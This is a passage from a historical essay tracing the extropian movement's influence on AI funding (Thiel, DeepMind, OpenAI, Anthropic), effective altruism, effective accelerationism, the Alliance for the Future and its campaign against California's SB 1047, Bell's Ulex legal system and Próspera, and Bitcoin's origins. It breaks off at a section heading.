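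In May 2006 the institute held its first Singularity Summit, at Stanford. *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13*, a notice sent to SL4, lists Thiel as a speaker alongside Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Drexler and Max More. A year later, Boing Boing's *Singularity Institute raising money for "stable self-improving systems"* (2007) announced another appeal, for $400,000 in matching funds. Thiel provided half of that, according to Live Forever Club's *Thiel Foundation*, which puts his foundation's total gifts to the institute at more than $1,627,000. The club is not a strong source, but the total is plausible for support that lasted until 2015.

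Thiel also helped other groups close to the extropians. At a fundraising event described in Xconomy's *Peter Thiel Challenges Silicon Valley's Wealthy to Back "Breakthrough" Philanthropic Causes*, he offered to match each guest's donations to eight organisations, up to $1,000 per organisation. The eight included the Singularity Institute, the Foresight Institute and Humanity Plus, formerly Bostrom's World Transhumanist Association.

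In his comment on Roots of Progress, Max More wrote with some regret that he and Bell had started the Extropy Institute "before Silicon Valley gave millions to organizations that grew out of our movement". Thiel's early money helped the institute grow, but he later turned against people who warn about AI.

### From Peter Voss to DeepMind

Shane Legg, a researcher from New Zealand, worked for two AI companies with extropian connections before he co-founded DeepMind. They were Goertzel's WebMind and a company that belonged to Peter Voss, an engineer and entrepreneur. In December 2001, Voss (2001) told the extropians in *Adaptive Intelligence Inc* that he was starting a company to build a "general intelligence software engine". He wanted investors and bright, keen programmers, who did not need experience of AI.

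The encyclopedia article *Shane Legg* lists Adaptive Intelligence among Legg's employers. A former director of the Extropy Institute remembers working with Voss and Legg at Adaptive Intelligence between 2001 and 2003, according to *The Future Is Extropian*, a summary of his memoir. He wants to credit the extropians with much of modern technology, so his larger claims call for caution, but the encyclopedia article supports him on Legg's employment. Neither source shows that Legg was active on the list.

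The three men also named the field. In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, Goertzel recalls that around 2002 he was looking for a title for a book on powerful AI, and Legg suggested "artificial general intelligence", or AGI. Voss told Intel in an interview that all three had chosen the term together. Goertzel later learned that another writer, Mark Gubrud, had used it in 1997.

Legg then took a doctorate in Switzerland but stayed in touch with this community. In 2008 he debated Friendly AI with Yudkowsky on Overcoming Bias. At Halloween 2009 he spoke on "Machine Super Intelligence" to about 50 people at a British transhumanist group. His last slide set out a "Halloween Scenario" for the early 2020s, which worried the futurist David Wood enough that he wrote a post about it, *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's* (Wood, 2009).

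Legg founded DeepMind in 2010 with Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist and former chess prodigy, and Mustafa Suleyman. That August Hassabis spoke at the Singularity Summit in San Francisco about how the brain replays experiences during sleep. According to *DeepMind and Google*, a magazine article on the company, the talk was an excuse to get one minute with Thiel, who paid for the conference. Hassabis had spent a year trying to get an invitation.

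According to *Book Review*, an essay on Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, *The Infinity Machine*, Legg took Hassabis to the summit and introduced him to Yudkowsky, who introduced them both to Thiel. Business Insider, citing *The New York Times*, reports that Hassabis then caught Thiel's interest by talking about chess, particularly why a bishop and a knight are worth the same but have different strengths. Thiel invited the founders back the next day and later invested about $2.25 million, DeepMind's first significant funding.

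If the Live Forever Club's total is right, Thiel invested more in DeepMind than he ever donated to the institute that was trying to make AI safe, though he expected a return on DeepMind.

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who began donating to the Singularity Institute around this time, invested in DeepMind's later rounds and ended up with about 1 per cent of the company. Thiel had lost interest by late 2012. According to *Book review*, another discussion of Mallaby's book, Thiel thought DeepMind had become too expensive and too mainstream. Google bought the company in 2014.

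### Where effective altruism came in

Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and argument to work out how people can do the most good with their money or careers. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* calls Yudkowsky a key thinker behind the movement and its founders. Evans's *Extropia's Children, Chapter 1* traces the movement, "via Harry Potter", to a teenager who joined a mailing list.

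Both accounts overstate the list's influence. Effective altruism took its name in 2011, and its main philosophers were Peter Singer, Toby Ord and William MacAskill. Singer had argued in 1972, seven years before Yudkowsky was born, that people in rich countries must give far more to famine relief. The movement's early causes were poverty and the suffering of farm animals, neither of which interested the extropians much. The charity evaluator GiveWell, which supplied the movement's most careful research on where to give, also began independently of the list.

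People from the two lines met in the early 2010s and at first did not get on especially well. Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell talked to the Singularity Institute's staff in February 2011 and corresponded with Tallinn about its work that summer. In May 2012 he explained on LessWrong why GiveWell would not recommend the institute to donors. Relations improved under Luke Muehlhauser, who directed the institute from 2011 to 2015. Some of the staff also moved into effective altruism. Amy Willey Labenz, who produced the Singularity Summits from 2010 to 2012, later organised several of its main conferences.

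Effective altruists took from this circle the idea that AI might be the greatest danger to humanity, partly through Bostrom's arguments about how many people could live in the future. In return, they brought a great deal of money. Karnofsky later ran Open Philanthropy, which gave away the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and became one of the largest funders of AI safety research. Donors who followed Singer could care about extinction without sharing the extropians' optimism, as long as they believed that future people count and that the risk was real.

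### OpenAI and Anthropic

The best evidence of a link to OpenAI comes from its head, Sam Altman, who said Yudkowsky was "critical in the decision" to start the company, according to The Spectator. Altman had also praised Bostrom's *Superintelligence* shortly before OpenAI launched in December 2015. Thiel was among the backers OpenAI named at the launch.

Altman's acknowledgement is worth taking seriously because he had no obvious reason to flatter a critic. But he made it in a short post in 2023, more than seven years after the decision to start OpenAI, and did not explain how Yudkowsky had affected that decision. The founders also had other motives, including wanting a rival to Google, which by then owned DeepMind. Effective altruists became involved in 2017, when Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million and Karnofsky joined its board.

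The evidence is weaker still for Anthropic, which Dario Amodei and other former OpenAI staff founded in 2021. Timelines records that Amodei was on the phone call that opened the 2011 correspondence between Karnofsky and Tallinn about the Singularity Institute. So he had heard the institute's case ten years before he co-founded Anthropic, though the call is not evidence of what he thought of it. Firmer evidence is that Tallinn, who had been paying for Yudkowsky's work since 2010, led Anthropic's first large investment round.

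Both companies trained large neural networks, a technical method that came from university laboratories and companies such as Google, not from the extropians. Yudkowsky had wanted to design a mind whose goals its makers could understand, and he distrusted the neural network approach from the beginning.

### Did the warnings speed up AI?

In the same 2023 post, Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI, citing DeepMind's funding and OpenAI's founding. Yudkowsky has never taken this as a compliment. He has written that OpenAI's launch badly damaged humanity's chances because it turned a fairly cooperative field into a contest over who would own the result.

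On this view, the warnings did harm because people who heard that superintelligence would decide the future concluded they should build it before somebody worse did. DeepMind's sale to Google alarmed the people who went on to found OpenAI, and some of OpenAI's staff later left to start Anthropic. Each new company was meant to be safer than the last, but also added a competitor to the kind of race Vinge had feared.

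Others think powerful AI was coming anyway, and that it is better for people who worry about the risks to be in charge of it. Legg discussed those risks in an interview on LessWrong in 2011, and in 2023 he signed a public statement that AI might cause human extinction. If Thiel had refused to fund DeepMind, a company whose founders had never thought about the risks might have taken its place.

How much this backing mattered depends on how hard it would have been to find the money elsewhere. In the early 2000s, talk of AGI "would put you on the lunatic fringe", as *Shane Legg* puts it, and in 2010 very few investors would have listened to Hassabis. Thiel's backing probably mattered then, but within about two years Thiel himself considered the field too mainstream. In 2012 a team at the University of Toronto, with no connection to this circle, showed how well large neural networks could recognise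 images, and big companies began to compete for such researchers. So the Singularity Institute and its friends may have led one important company to start a few years earlier, but they are very unlikely to have caused the boom that followed.

The more hopeful view, that worried founders make AI safer, holds only if they act on their worry even when doing so hurts their business, for instance by holding back a product when a rival is about to release a similar one. An interview or a signature on a statement is weak evidence that they would.

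## Did effective accelerationism come from the extropians?

Effective accelerationism, usually shortened to e/acc, closely resembles the extropian movement, but there is little evidence that its founders got their ideas from it. E/acc began online in 2022 and favours the fastest possible development of AI, without regulation. Its founders credited the physicist Jeremy England and the British philosopher Nick Land. They also said they were reacting against effective altruism and two former members of the Extropians list, Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, and this opposition is the best-documented link between e/acc and the list.

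### How it began

E/acc grew out of conversations in Twitter's audio chat rooms. One regular was Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google. He used the name Beff Jezos, a play on the name of Amazon's founder. Another regular called himself bayeslord. The two told the story in March 2023 in a public conversation with the investor Marc Andreessen, recorded in the notes *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023). Between five and 20 people would talk at three or four in the morning, and over a month or two Verdon and bayeslord worked out what they agreed on. They wanted to tease effective altruists, and a user called Zesty came up with the name.

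Verdon announced the movement in May 2022. He called it "a direct product" of Twitter's "schizosphere", according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. Several users asked what it was.

The founders had personal reasons as well as political ones. Verdon said thinking about the heat death of the universe had once made him a nihilist, and that he recovered by working out where life and intelligence were heading. Talented friends of his became depressed about the future after reading LessWrong or Yudkowsky, and he wanted to spread "a viral ideology of positivity" among people like them. The investor Joe Lonsdale, who interviewed him, describes e/acc as a counterforce to movements that sow distrust of technology.

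For bayeslord, the trigger was Bostrom's 2019 paper "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis". Bostrom compared inventions to balls drawn from an urn, one of which might destroy any civilization that draws it. He argued that if such an invention exists, only much stronger policing and global government could protect people from it. bayeslord took this as a recommendation for a world government with "a global panopticon", and during the pandemic began to think that something like it might happen. That reading overstates the paper, since Bostrom presented these powers as necessary for safety in a vulnerable world and acknowledged that they were dangerous too.

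In December 2023 *Forbes* revealed who Beff Jezos was. By then Verdon had founded a company called Extropic, which designs computer hardware for AI.

### From heat to capitalism

On 10 July 2022 Jezos and bayeslord published *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, a list of short points that starts with physics and ends with a case against regulating AI. The opening points draw on England's idea of "dissipative adaptation", which is about how matter behaves when an outside source keeps supplying it with energy.

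England's idea builds on an exact result about small systems that exchange heat with their surroundings. For any particular sequence of changes:

P(forward) / P(reverse) = e^(*Q*/*kT*)

Here *Q* is the heat released, *T* is the temperature of the surroundings, and *k* is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. A change that releases heat equal to ten times *kT* is about 22,000 times more likely to happen than to run backwards. Changes that release a lot of heat are therefore unlikely to reverse. England suggested that if an energy source keeps pushing matter through such changes, the matter may end up in arrangements that are unusually good at absorbing energy from that source and giving it off as heat.

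This does not break the law that total disorder increases, because an orderly thing can increase the disorder around it. *Q/A on Artificial Intelligence (AI) and effective accelerationism (e/acc)* (Prisco, 2024) illustrates this with an empty room that gets messier very slowly, so the universe speeds things up by putting a teenager in it.

Verdon and bayeslord extended the idea in several steps:

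1. Living things capture energy and copy themselves, and more copies use up more energy. Evolution is a special case of England's principle.
2. Intelligence does the same job faster, by finding patterns that lead to resources.
3. Companies and states are "meta-organisms" made of many people, and they compete for resources too.
4. Markets send resources to the meta-organisms that are most useful to civilization, so capitalism is itself a form of intelligence.
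5. Regulation makes these organisms more alike, which slows adaptation.
6. People should help the process along instead of trying to slow it down.

The argument already has a problem with its physics. Verdon and bayeslord wrote that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more energy and turns it into entropy. But the formula compares how likely a change is with how likely its reversal is. Comparing two different futures also requires knowing how easily matter can reach each one. A coal seam would release a lot of heat if it burned, but it can lie underground for 300 million years because nothing ignites it.

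Intelligence is also a minor source of entropy so far. Humanity uses about 6 × 10²⁰ joules of energy a year, and the Sun radiates more than that every two millionths of a second. Anyone who wanted only entropy could rely on the stars to produce it. Verdon and bayeslord seem to have wanted something else, because their early points describe civilization as converting energy "to more entropy", but by the end they write "to utility". Utility depends on what somebody wants and is not a thermodynamic quantity.

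For the step about regulation, they relied on Fisher's theorem, a result in evolutionary biology. In its simplest form:

rate of change of average fitness = variance in fitness

Suppose half of an industry, by size, grows at 10 per cent a year and the other half does not grow. The average growth rate is 5 per cent and the variance is 0.05², or 0.0025, so the average rises by about a quarter of a percentage point in a year as the growing firms become a larger share of the industry. If the two halves grow at 4 and 6 per cent instead, the variance is 0.0001 and the average rises 25 times more slowly.

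In the 2023 conversation, Verdon gave the example of the pandemic, when China had one policy while American states tried different ones and could learn from each other. This is a fair argument for experiments, but it depends on a failed experiment damaging only the place that tried it. Verdon conceded that more variety brings "more potential for downside" as well as for gain, and Bostrom's objection to trial and error applies if the downside includes extinction.

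### Following the will of the universe

Even if the physics is correct, it only describes what tends to happen. Verdon and bayeslord wrote that e/acc aims to follow the "will of the universe", but treating a tendency as a goal requires a further premise about what is good. A reader objected below the essay with a story about a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because it is the will of the universe that her nutrients return to the soil, and who spends the appointment explaining the nitrogen cycle. The doctor may be right about the nitrogen cycle, but that doesn't justify refusing to treat her.

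Some supporters of e/acc answer that fighting the universe is pointless because the universe always wins. But then helping it is just as pointless, since the result will be the same. If human choices can change the result, people still have to decide which result they want.

Verdon had a better answer. According to a defender quoted in the LessWrong page *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists*, he did not expect AI to kill everyone, because a world with less consciousness would have lower value. In the *Notes*, he and bayeslord also predicted that unconscious "zombie" intelligences would lose out to conscious ones. Many people could accept consciousness as a goal, but that goal does not come from thermodynamics. The prediction is also doubtful. In 2002 Bostrom feared that competition would favour efficient minds with no consciousness, and nobody understands consciousness well enough to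 settle the question.

Giulio Prisco agreed that people should align with the will of the universe, and added that people are part of the universe, so their own hopes must count as part of its will. This makes the doctrine kinder, but it also leaves no basis for recommending anything, because the wishes of regulators must count too.

The case for e/acc is stronger without its appeal to physics. Andreessen argued in the 2023 conversation that the main problem since the 1970s had been stagnation, and that slow growth makes politics a fight over a fixed amount of wealth. Verdon and bayeslord argued that officials cannot steer a complicated economy because their models are simple and their information is incomplete. Max More made nearly the same argument about planners in 1991. Both versions are weak against a ban on a single known danger.

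### The ancestor they named

In a footnote to the *Notes*, Verdon and bayeslord credited Nick Land with a "founding text for accelerationism" that also treated capitalism as a form of intelligence. Land taught philosophy at the University of Warwick in the 1990s, and wrote in a 1994 essay that "nothing human makes it out of the near-future." He and others at Warwick formed a group called the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit, which mixed French theory, science fiction and the occult, and expected technology and capitalism to end human control.

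Land had no name for this at first. The academic Benjamin Noys coined "accelerationism" for it in 2008, according to Kritik Bakis' *Silicon Valley's Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher*. Left-wing writers then adopted the word for the hope that automation would lead to socialism, and neo-Nazis later used it for terrorism meant to bring about social collapse. Verdon's movement has little in common with either, though the shared name has caused confusion.

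In *A Conversation with Nick Land (Part 2)*, Lê explains how capitalism can look like a machine with aims of its own, because people who set out to use machines to get what they want end up working to improve the machines. Competition forces each firm to spend most of its profits on better equipment, which earns more profits to spend the same way. Firms then learn from prices which improvements worked.

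Andreessen tried to summarize Land in the 2023 conversation. He said people had been building crude AI out of companies, markets and science for 300 years, and would now do it "the real way". He noted that in Land's version people might be the system's slaves, but he thought the process was "actually good". Another speaker replied that this was what made the accelerationism "effective". E/acc adopted much of Land's theory but rejected his pessimism about people.

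Land's influence also makes it harder to trace e/acc's ideas to the extropians. When Lê asked which Austrian economists he felt closest to, Land named Friedrich Hayek first, because his instincts were so perfectly "in the tradition of spontaneous order". More had also taken his fifth principle, spontaneous order, from Hayek. So the idea's presence in e/acc doesn't by itself show whether it came from More, from Land or directly from Hayek.

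The newsletter Ecstatic Integration calls Warwick accelerationism "a nihilist version" of Californian extropianism. The description is apt, since both groups expected technology to take intelligence beyond human limits, but this similarity is not evidence that the groups were in contact.

### The two manifestos and the Extropian Principles

Andreessen, who co-founded Netscape and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, published e/acc's best-known statement, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, in October 2023. It has 5,200 words in 15 parts and uses the phrase "We believe" 113 times (Fortune, 2023). Andreessen (2023) listed sustainability, tech ethics and existential risk among the movement's enemies. He also attacked the precautionary principle, as More had done in 2004, but did not mention More's proactionary principle.

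The two e/acc texts agree with each other less than their shared reputation suggests.

| | Extropian Principles | *Notes* | Andreessen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | No limit is permanent | Civilization should capture ever more energy | Societies grow or die; Earth could hold 50 billion people |
| Optimism | A habit of mind that people practise | Faith in adaptation | Technology can solve any material problem |
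| Spontaneous order | A principle until 1998, then replaced by the open society | Markets are a form of intelligence | Markets beat planners, for Hayek's reasons |
| The individual | Chooses their own development | A part of larger organisms | Admired for ambition and strength |
| Death | People should overcome ageing and death | Not discussed | Slowing AI costs lives and is "a form of murder" |
| Must humans survive? | Individuals may become posthuman | Intelligence matters, whatever carries it | Yes; the machines work for people |

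Extropianism and effective accelerationism are most alike in their views on growth and markets, though even there More later took greater care than his successors. In a later talk, *Apotheosis and Perpetual Progress*, he recalled dropping the phrase "boundless expansion" because some people thought extropians wanted to "pave over everything in the universe". Readers of the *Notes* could easily get the same impression of effective accelerationists.

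More and Andreessen have fairly similar views on optimism. Both tell readers to stop complaining and start building. Verdon and bayeslord ask readers to trust a process that operates whether or not anyone is optimistic, although Verdon also encouraged people to believe in their own power to act.

The texts differ most in how they treat the individual. Max More wanted each person to live as long as they liked and to decide what to become. The *Notes* treat people mainly as members of companies and civilizations that process energy. They don't mention individual death or promise the revival from cryonic storage that some extropians hoped for.

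More used "extropy" only as a metaphor, while Verdon and bayeslord used "entropy" in its physical sense and tried to derive values from it. This difference is larger than the apparent one between favouring order and favouring disorder, since both the extropians and the effective accelerationists wanted more complex and intelligent civilizations.

### Biology and the survival of people

Verdon and bayeslord distinguished e/acc from transhumanism. They wrote that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", meaning they did not care whether life and intelligence run on cells or chips. They thought intelligence would have to become non-biological to reach the stars, and compared attachment to the human form with the old belief that the Sun goes round the Earth.

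This is a poor description of the extropians, who hoped to copy their own minds into computers. More (2013) acknowledged in *The Philosophy of Transhumanism* that transhumanists disagree among themselves, but few of them had ever treated biology as sacred. The real difference is over personal survival. An uploaded extropian would expect to still be the same person, while e/acc would succeed on its own terms if machines with no human past filled the galaxy.

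Palladium's *Make Yourself Human Again* (2023) concluded that anyone who takes powerful AI seriously must see e/acc as a plan to speed up "the replacement and extinction of humanity by machines". That overstates what its supporters want. Many of them think markets will keep AI useful to people, and Andreessen insists that the machines serve humanity. But Verdon and bayeslord gave no reason why a process that favours better users of energy would keep humans alive if machines used it better. Hans Moravec had calmly accepted the prospect of machines replacing humanity in the 1990s, so the extropian circle included this view as well as More's hopes for individual people.

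### Counting the patron saints

Andreessen ended his manifesto with a list of more than 50 "Patron Saints of Techno-Optimism" and told readers to study their work in place of footnotes. Four of the names are connected to the extropians' reading lists. Books by David Friedman and Julian Simon were on the main list of ten, and Andreessen also borrowed Simon's phrase "the ultimate resource" for people. John Galt is the hero of Ayn Rand's *Atlas Shrugged*, which was on the same list. In 1998, More added Hayek to his longer list.

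All four matches concern markets or individual liberty, and an American libertarian could find those books without meeting an extropian. Andreessen left out the writers who gave the extropians their technical hopes, including Eric Drexler and Moravec. He also left out More, Robin Hanson and Vernor Vinge. He included Ray Kurzweil and Kevin Kelly, who had some connection with the extropians but were famous for other reasons.

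Land is on the list, as The Spectator's *In conversation with Nick Land, the 'father of accelerationism'* notes. The list also includes Beff Jezos, bayeslord and Filippo Tommaso Marinetti, the Italian poet who founded Futurism in 1909 and later supported Mussolini. Andreessen's own manifesto adapts a passage from Marinetti's.

### A company called Extropic

The name of Verdon's company, Extropic, is the most suggestive piece of evidence. Extropians had been using "extropy" and "extropic" for more than 30 years, and Verdon, who said in 2023 that he had long had a "posthumanist/transhumanist bent", could have come across the word. But the name would also suit a company whose hardware is meant to use random thermal motion for computing. The passages of its $14.1 million funding announcement that appear in Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* (2023) explain the technology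 in terms of thermodynamics but do not explain the name.

When someone asked in March 2023 how e/acc had started, Verdon and bayeslord talked about physics, big companies, effective altruists and Bostrom, but did not mention the extropians. Stronger evidence that e/acc did not acknowledge them comes from More, who published an essay on the movement's origins in October 2024. In his summary, which the Lifeboat Foundation reposted, he refers to e/acc's "unacknowledged roots in extropian transhumanism". He had good reason to cite an acknowledgement if he had found one.

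More noted that the economics writer Noah Smith had seen "extropian enthusiasm" in e/acc. Smith used the phrase to praise Andreessen's manifesto in Noahpinion's *Thoughts on techno-optimism*. He was describing the manifesto's mood, not where Andreessen got his ideas.

### What the veterans thought

Prisco welcomed e/acc more warmly than most. In December 2023 he wrote that the extropians had set his mind "on fire" in the 1990s and that e/acc gave him "similar vibes". He had looked for reasons not to adopt the label and found none. He pointed out that although e/acc was mostly about AI, it covered everything the extropian lists used to discuss, including nanotechnology, uploading and space travel. In 2024 he called it a version of extropianism "adapted to this decade".

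Prisco knew the older movement from the inside, so the resemblance he saw in e/acc is good evidence that the two are alike. It is weaker evidence that one came from the other, because he also counts Russian cosmism and Italian Futurism in the same family and writes of a "common spirit" that keeps returning. He also read some of his own hopes into e/acc. He expects superintelligent machines to replace people as the leading form of life but to "take us with them", perhaps as uploaded minds, whereas the *Notes* give no assurance that people will be taken along.

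His one serious reservation was about Land, who, as he described it, pictured history as an engine indifferent to human suffering. He disagreed with that picture and wanted an e/acc "with a human face". More recently, in *A conversation with Max More*, he said he was moving away from the label "transhumanist" and towards "Extropian".

Max More was less supportive of e/acc. He concluded that it was "more right than wrong", but criticised its instruction to follow the will of the universe and thought its founders had misunderstood transhumanism. He proposed a variant, "long/acc", which would accelerate research on extending life. This restored a goal that Verdon and bayeslord had left out, and it fits More's lifelong concern with ageing better than a general call for more powerful machines does.

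Yudkowsky was one of the people e/acc's founders first opposed. They complained that he made talented engineers despair, which is almost the reverse of his own complaint about More in 1999, when he said that somebody had to keep track of the threats.

### A middle position, and e/acc in 2026

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed a compromise called d/acc in November 2023. The "d" stands for defence, decentralization and democracy. Buterin wanted to speed up technologies that protect people without giving anyone control over them, such as vaccines, clean indoor air and secure software. He shared e/acc's distrust of central power, but he thought the pursuit of profit alone would not lead people to develop the right technologies, and he was much more worried about superintelligence than e/acc's supporters were. His proposal is close to Bostrom's differential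 technological development, though Buterin is more suspicious of governments.

Critics who reject the whole debate consider such distinctions small. Truthdig's *'Effective Accelerationism' and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia* places e/acc and effective altruism about an inch apart on a five-foot map of ideologies, because both look forward to much the same future in space. However, people on the two sides want opposite laws on questions such as whether to stop training larger models.

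E/acc's founders and backers have continued to promote it, mainly through interviews. Andreessen and Ellis (2025) discussed its roots in thermodynamics in *AI and Accelerationism with Marc Andreessen*. Verdon explained the physics again in an interview for the documentary *Machine God*, and the physicist Steve Hsu published the interview. On 1 January 2026 Andreessen's firm reposted *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz*, a conversation first broadcast in October 2023. The movement's main texts still date from 2022 and 2023. It has no membership list, so its size is unknown, and many people who once put "e/acc" beside their names online may have meant little more than that they liked technology.

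## What became of the extropians' politics?

The extropians' libertarian politics survived through a few members, but no party or institution inherited them. Perry Metzger, who set up the mailing list in 1991, helped found a Washington group that opposes the regulation of AI. Tom Bell, the co-founder who coined "extropy", wrote a legal code that at least two special economic zones have used. But most people now lobbying for faster AI development have no known extropian past. Some former extropians and fellow transhumanists moved left or avoided politics.

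### Perry Metzger and the Alliance for the Future

Metzger had left the Extropians list by early 1994. In *Diminishing degrees of separation*, Fehlinger (2001) told the list that he had searched its archive for Metzger and at first found only one message, from 1997. He paraphrased it as "if you're all so smart, how come you aren't all rich?" A friend of Fehlinger's knew Metzger as a man who talked about living forever as calmly as other people talk about buying a car.

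Metzger is now chairman of Alliance for the Future, a non-profit that opposes what it calls the "escalating panic around AI". Its board also includes Guillaume Verdon, the founder of e/acc, and Jon Askonas, who teaches politics at the Catholic University of America. Brian Chau, a former machine learning engineer, was its executive director. Metzger's biography on the group's website doesn't mention the extropians, but it describes a computer scientist, entrepreneur and consultant. That fits the security specialist who started the list, so he is almost certainly the same man.

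Sources differ on who founded the Alliance. The Dynamist's podcast episode *AI-pocalypse Now?* (1 August 2023), with Metzger and Askonas as guests, introduces Metzger as the founder. The news site Transformer calls Chau the founder. The group's manifesto describes the Alliance as new and mentions the February 2024 scandal over Google's Gemini model. Metzger had probably begun organising the group by mid-2023, and it went public in early 2024 with Chau as director.

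The Alliance is the clearest working link between the extropians and e/acc, but it formed too late to explain the origin of e/acc's ideas. Verdon had announced e/acc in May 2022, more than a year before the podcast. The board is evidence that he and Metzger found they wanted the same policies.

### What the Alliance argued

In its manifesto, Alliance for the Future argued that governments should ban harmful acts and leave the technology alone. If somebody defrauds people with a program written in C++, a court punishes the fraudster, not everyone who uses C++. The group opposed licences and new agencies because established companies can use them to shut out competitors. It also quoted the commentator James Pethokoukis, who compared a government department for AI to a department for managing the whole economy.

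That argument is close to the one Max More took from Friedrich Hayek in 1991, and to his 2023 objection to a central department of AI. However, the manifesto quotes Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen, and no extropians.

Punishing misuse works for fraud, but like More's reliance on liability, it comes too late for the catastrophes that Yudkowsky and Bostrom fear.

Alliance for the Future addressed such fears a year later, when the federal government asked for advice on its AI plan. The group's *Response to a NSF/OSTP Request for Information* (2025) dismissed the extreme scenarios as unsupported and described much of the research behind them as "rigged experiments", without identifying the experiments. It added that people had too little experience of AI to do more than speculate about the risks. That lack of experience would also undermine the document's own claim that the benefits "dramatically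 outweigh" the risks.

The submission also cited Japan, which largely shut out Western technology after 1603 and could not resist the American fleet that arrived in 1853. More had made a similar point against Bill Joy in 2000, warning that careful countries would fall behind reckless ones. The comparison holds for technologies that strengthen whoever owns them, but a superintelligence that its owners could not control would not give them that advantage.

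Another Alliance for the Future paper, "Research Progress in AI is Continuous and Slowly Diminishing", supports Robin Hanson's side in the old argument about takeoff. It disputes the idea that AI could improve itself almost without limit in a few weeks. The paper dates from 2024, when AI did far less of the work of AI research than it does now.

The Alliance asks much more of government than the early extropians did. In its 2025 submission, it called for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to support open-source models, for the armed forces to prepare for wars between robots, and for the federal government to override state laws on AI. More's principle of spontaneous order was incompatible with such government direction, and he gave no special role to American military power.

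### The campaign against SB 1047

The group's first large campaign was against SB 1047, a California bill by state senator Scott Wiener. According to *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry* (Lovely, 2024), the bill applied only to models that cost at least $100 million to train and used more computing power than any known model at the time. Developers would have needed a way to shut a model down and would have had to give "reasonable assurance" that it would not cause a catastrophe, meaning at least $500 million in damage or an event with mass casualties.

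The Alliance told its supporters that the bill would create a division with "police powers" that could jail developers for the "thoughtcrime of doing AI research". Transformer's investigation *Alliance for the Future director Brian Chau has history of racist, sexist remarks* called these claims false. It also documented Chau's remarks, and he did not respond to its request for comment. False claims were common in the wider debate, according to Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill*, which points out that the bill exempted small startups and academics.

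Chau gave a better argument in Reason's *California Lawmakers Face Backlash Over Doomsday-Driven AI Bill*. He wrote that groups worried about extinction had been lobbying politicians while most academics and companies took no notice, so lawmakers had heard only one side. He also quoted the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who wanted laws to regulate uses of AI instead of the technology.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. The Alliance celebrated, but it was one small group among many opponents. Lovely judged that Andreessen Horowitz ran the most coordinated and intense opposition, and Google, Meta and OpenAI also objected. Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* lists the Alliance among other critics. There is no good evidence that the Alliance changed the result.

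The victory was also incomplete, because Newsom signed a milder bill that California lawmakers took up the next year. That bill, described in *How California's AI safety proposal could pose more risks* (Albergotti, 2025), required companies to report on safety.

Alliance for the Future has since adopted a softer tone. *Why We Signed the Coalition Letter on Federal AI Preemption* explains why the Alliance joined a campaign by Americans for Prosperity, a free-market lobbying group, to have Congress temporarily suspend certain state AI laws. It accepts that somebody should govern AI and argues about who should. The Alliance's home page now argues for "Human Centered Acceleration".

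### Private law and private money

Bell's project was older and stayed closer to its extropian beginnings. In his essay "Extropia", in issue 8 of the magazine, he argued that extropians should start work at once on a community where they could live by their principles. He wrote in an abstract posted to the thread *Wanted: Extropia Article* that this would protect their hopes from "apathy and doubt". He expected most of them to feel at home only in Extropolis, a city floating far above the Earth. According to Hughes, he had also written about David Friedman's idea of privately produced law in 1991.

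Bell became a law professor and focused on special jurisdictions, areas where a government lets different rules apply. He then created Ulex, which *Ulex, an Open Source Legal System, in One Page* (2018) describes as a legal system for these areas and for "seasteads", or settlements at sea. Ulex mostly combines existing rules from private and international organisations, as a programmer might build an operating system from tested parts. Communities adopt it by agreement rather than having a government impose it.

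Two places have used it, according to FEE's *Tom W. Bell*: Próspera, a zone on the Honduran island of Roatán, and the Digital Economic Zone of the Catawba Indian Nation. Charter Cities Institute's *Prospera, ZEDE Legislation and More* cites Bell's statement that Próspera runs on a modified version. Bell still speaks to transhumanists about this work. In *Decentralized Law in Practice* (Bell 2022), a talk for the Mormon Transhumanist Association, he presented both projects and a third, the Free Society Project.

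Próspera's constitution shows how much such a zone depends on its owners. According to *Honduras Próspera*, residents eventually elect five of the nine council members, while the promoter and organiser appoint the other four. A new rule needs a two-thirds majority, or six votes, so the elected members cannot pass one without an appointee's vote. Once the zone has 10,000 residents, they can repeal any rule by direct vote, which Bell calls "corrective democracy".

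Many Hondurans had not agreed to these arrangements, though residents may have. Honduras repealed the law behind the zones in 2022. Crowell & Moring's *A Crypto Libertarian Paradise Just Lost An Existential Battle With Honduras* quotes an official named Rosales, who says that Próspera could become a kind of tourist zone but will never get the "libertarian style" it wanted. Próspera expects Honduras to honour its treaties and stability agreements. International Relations Review's *Próspera, Honduras* (2025) reports that Thiel and Andreessen invested in Próspera. It also reports that a worker died after a construction accident there in 2024 and that there was no public inquiry, which critics took as a sign of what happens when companies regulate themselves.

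Digital money spread much further than private law, and it came from the same wish to replace institutions with technology. Extropy Institute's *Extropy n.2* (1993) lists Hal Finney's article "Protecting privacy with electronic cash" in its contents, and the cover of the magazine's issue 15 showed an imaginary banknote denominated in "hayeks". Finney, Nick Szabo and Wei Dai, who all wrote to the list, each designed a form of digital money before Bitcoin. In October 2008 someone using the name Satoshi Nakamoto announced Bitcoin on another mailing list, run by Metzger, according to Turing Church's *The extropian roots of cryptoeconomics*. Finney received the first Bitcoin payment. More later wrote on Roots of Progress that "Hal Finney and several other extropians created Bitcoin", but nobody has established who Nakamoto was, and Finney, Szabo and Dai all denied being Nakamoto.

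### Peter Thiel changes sides

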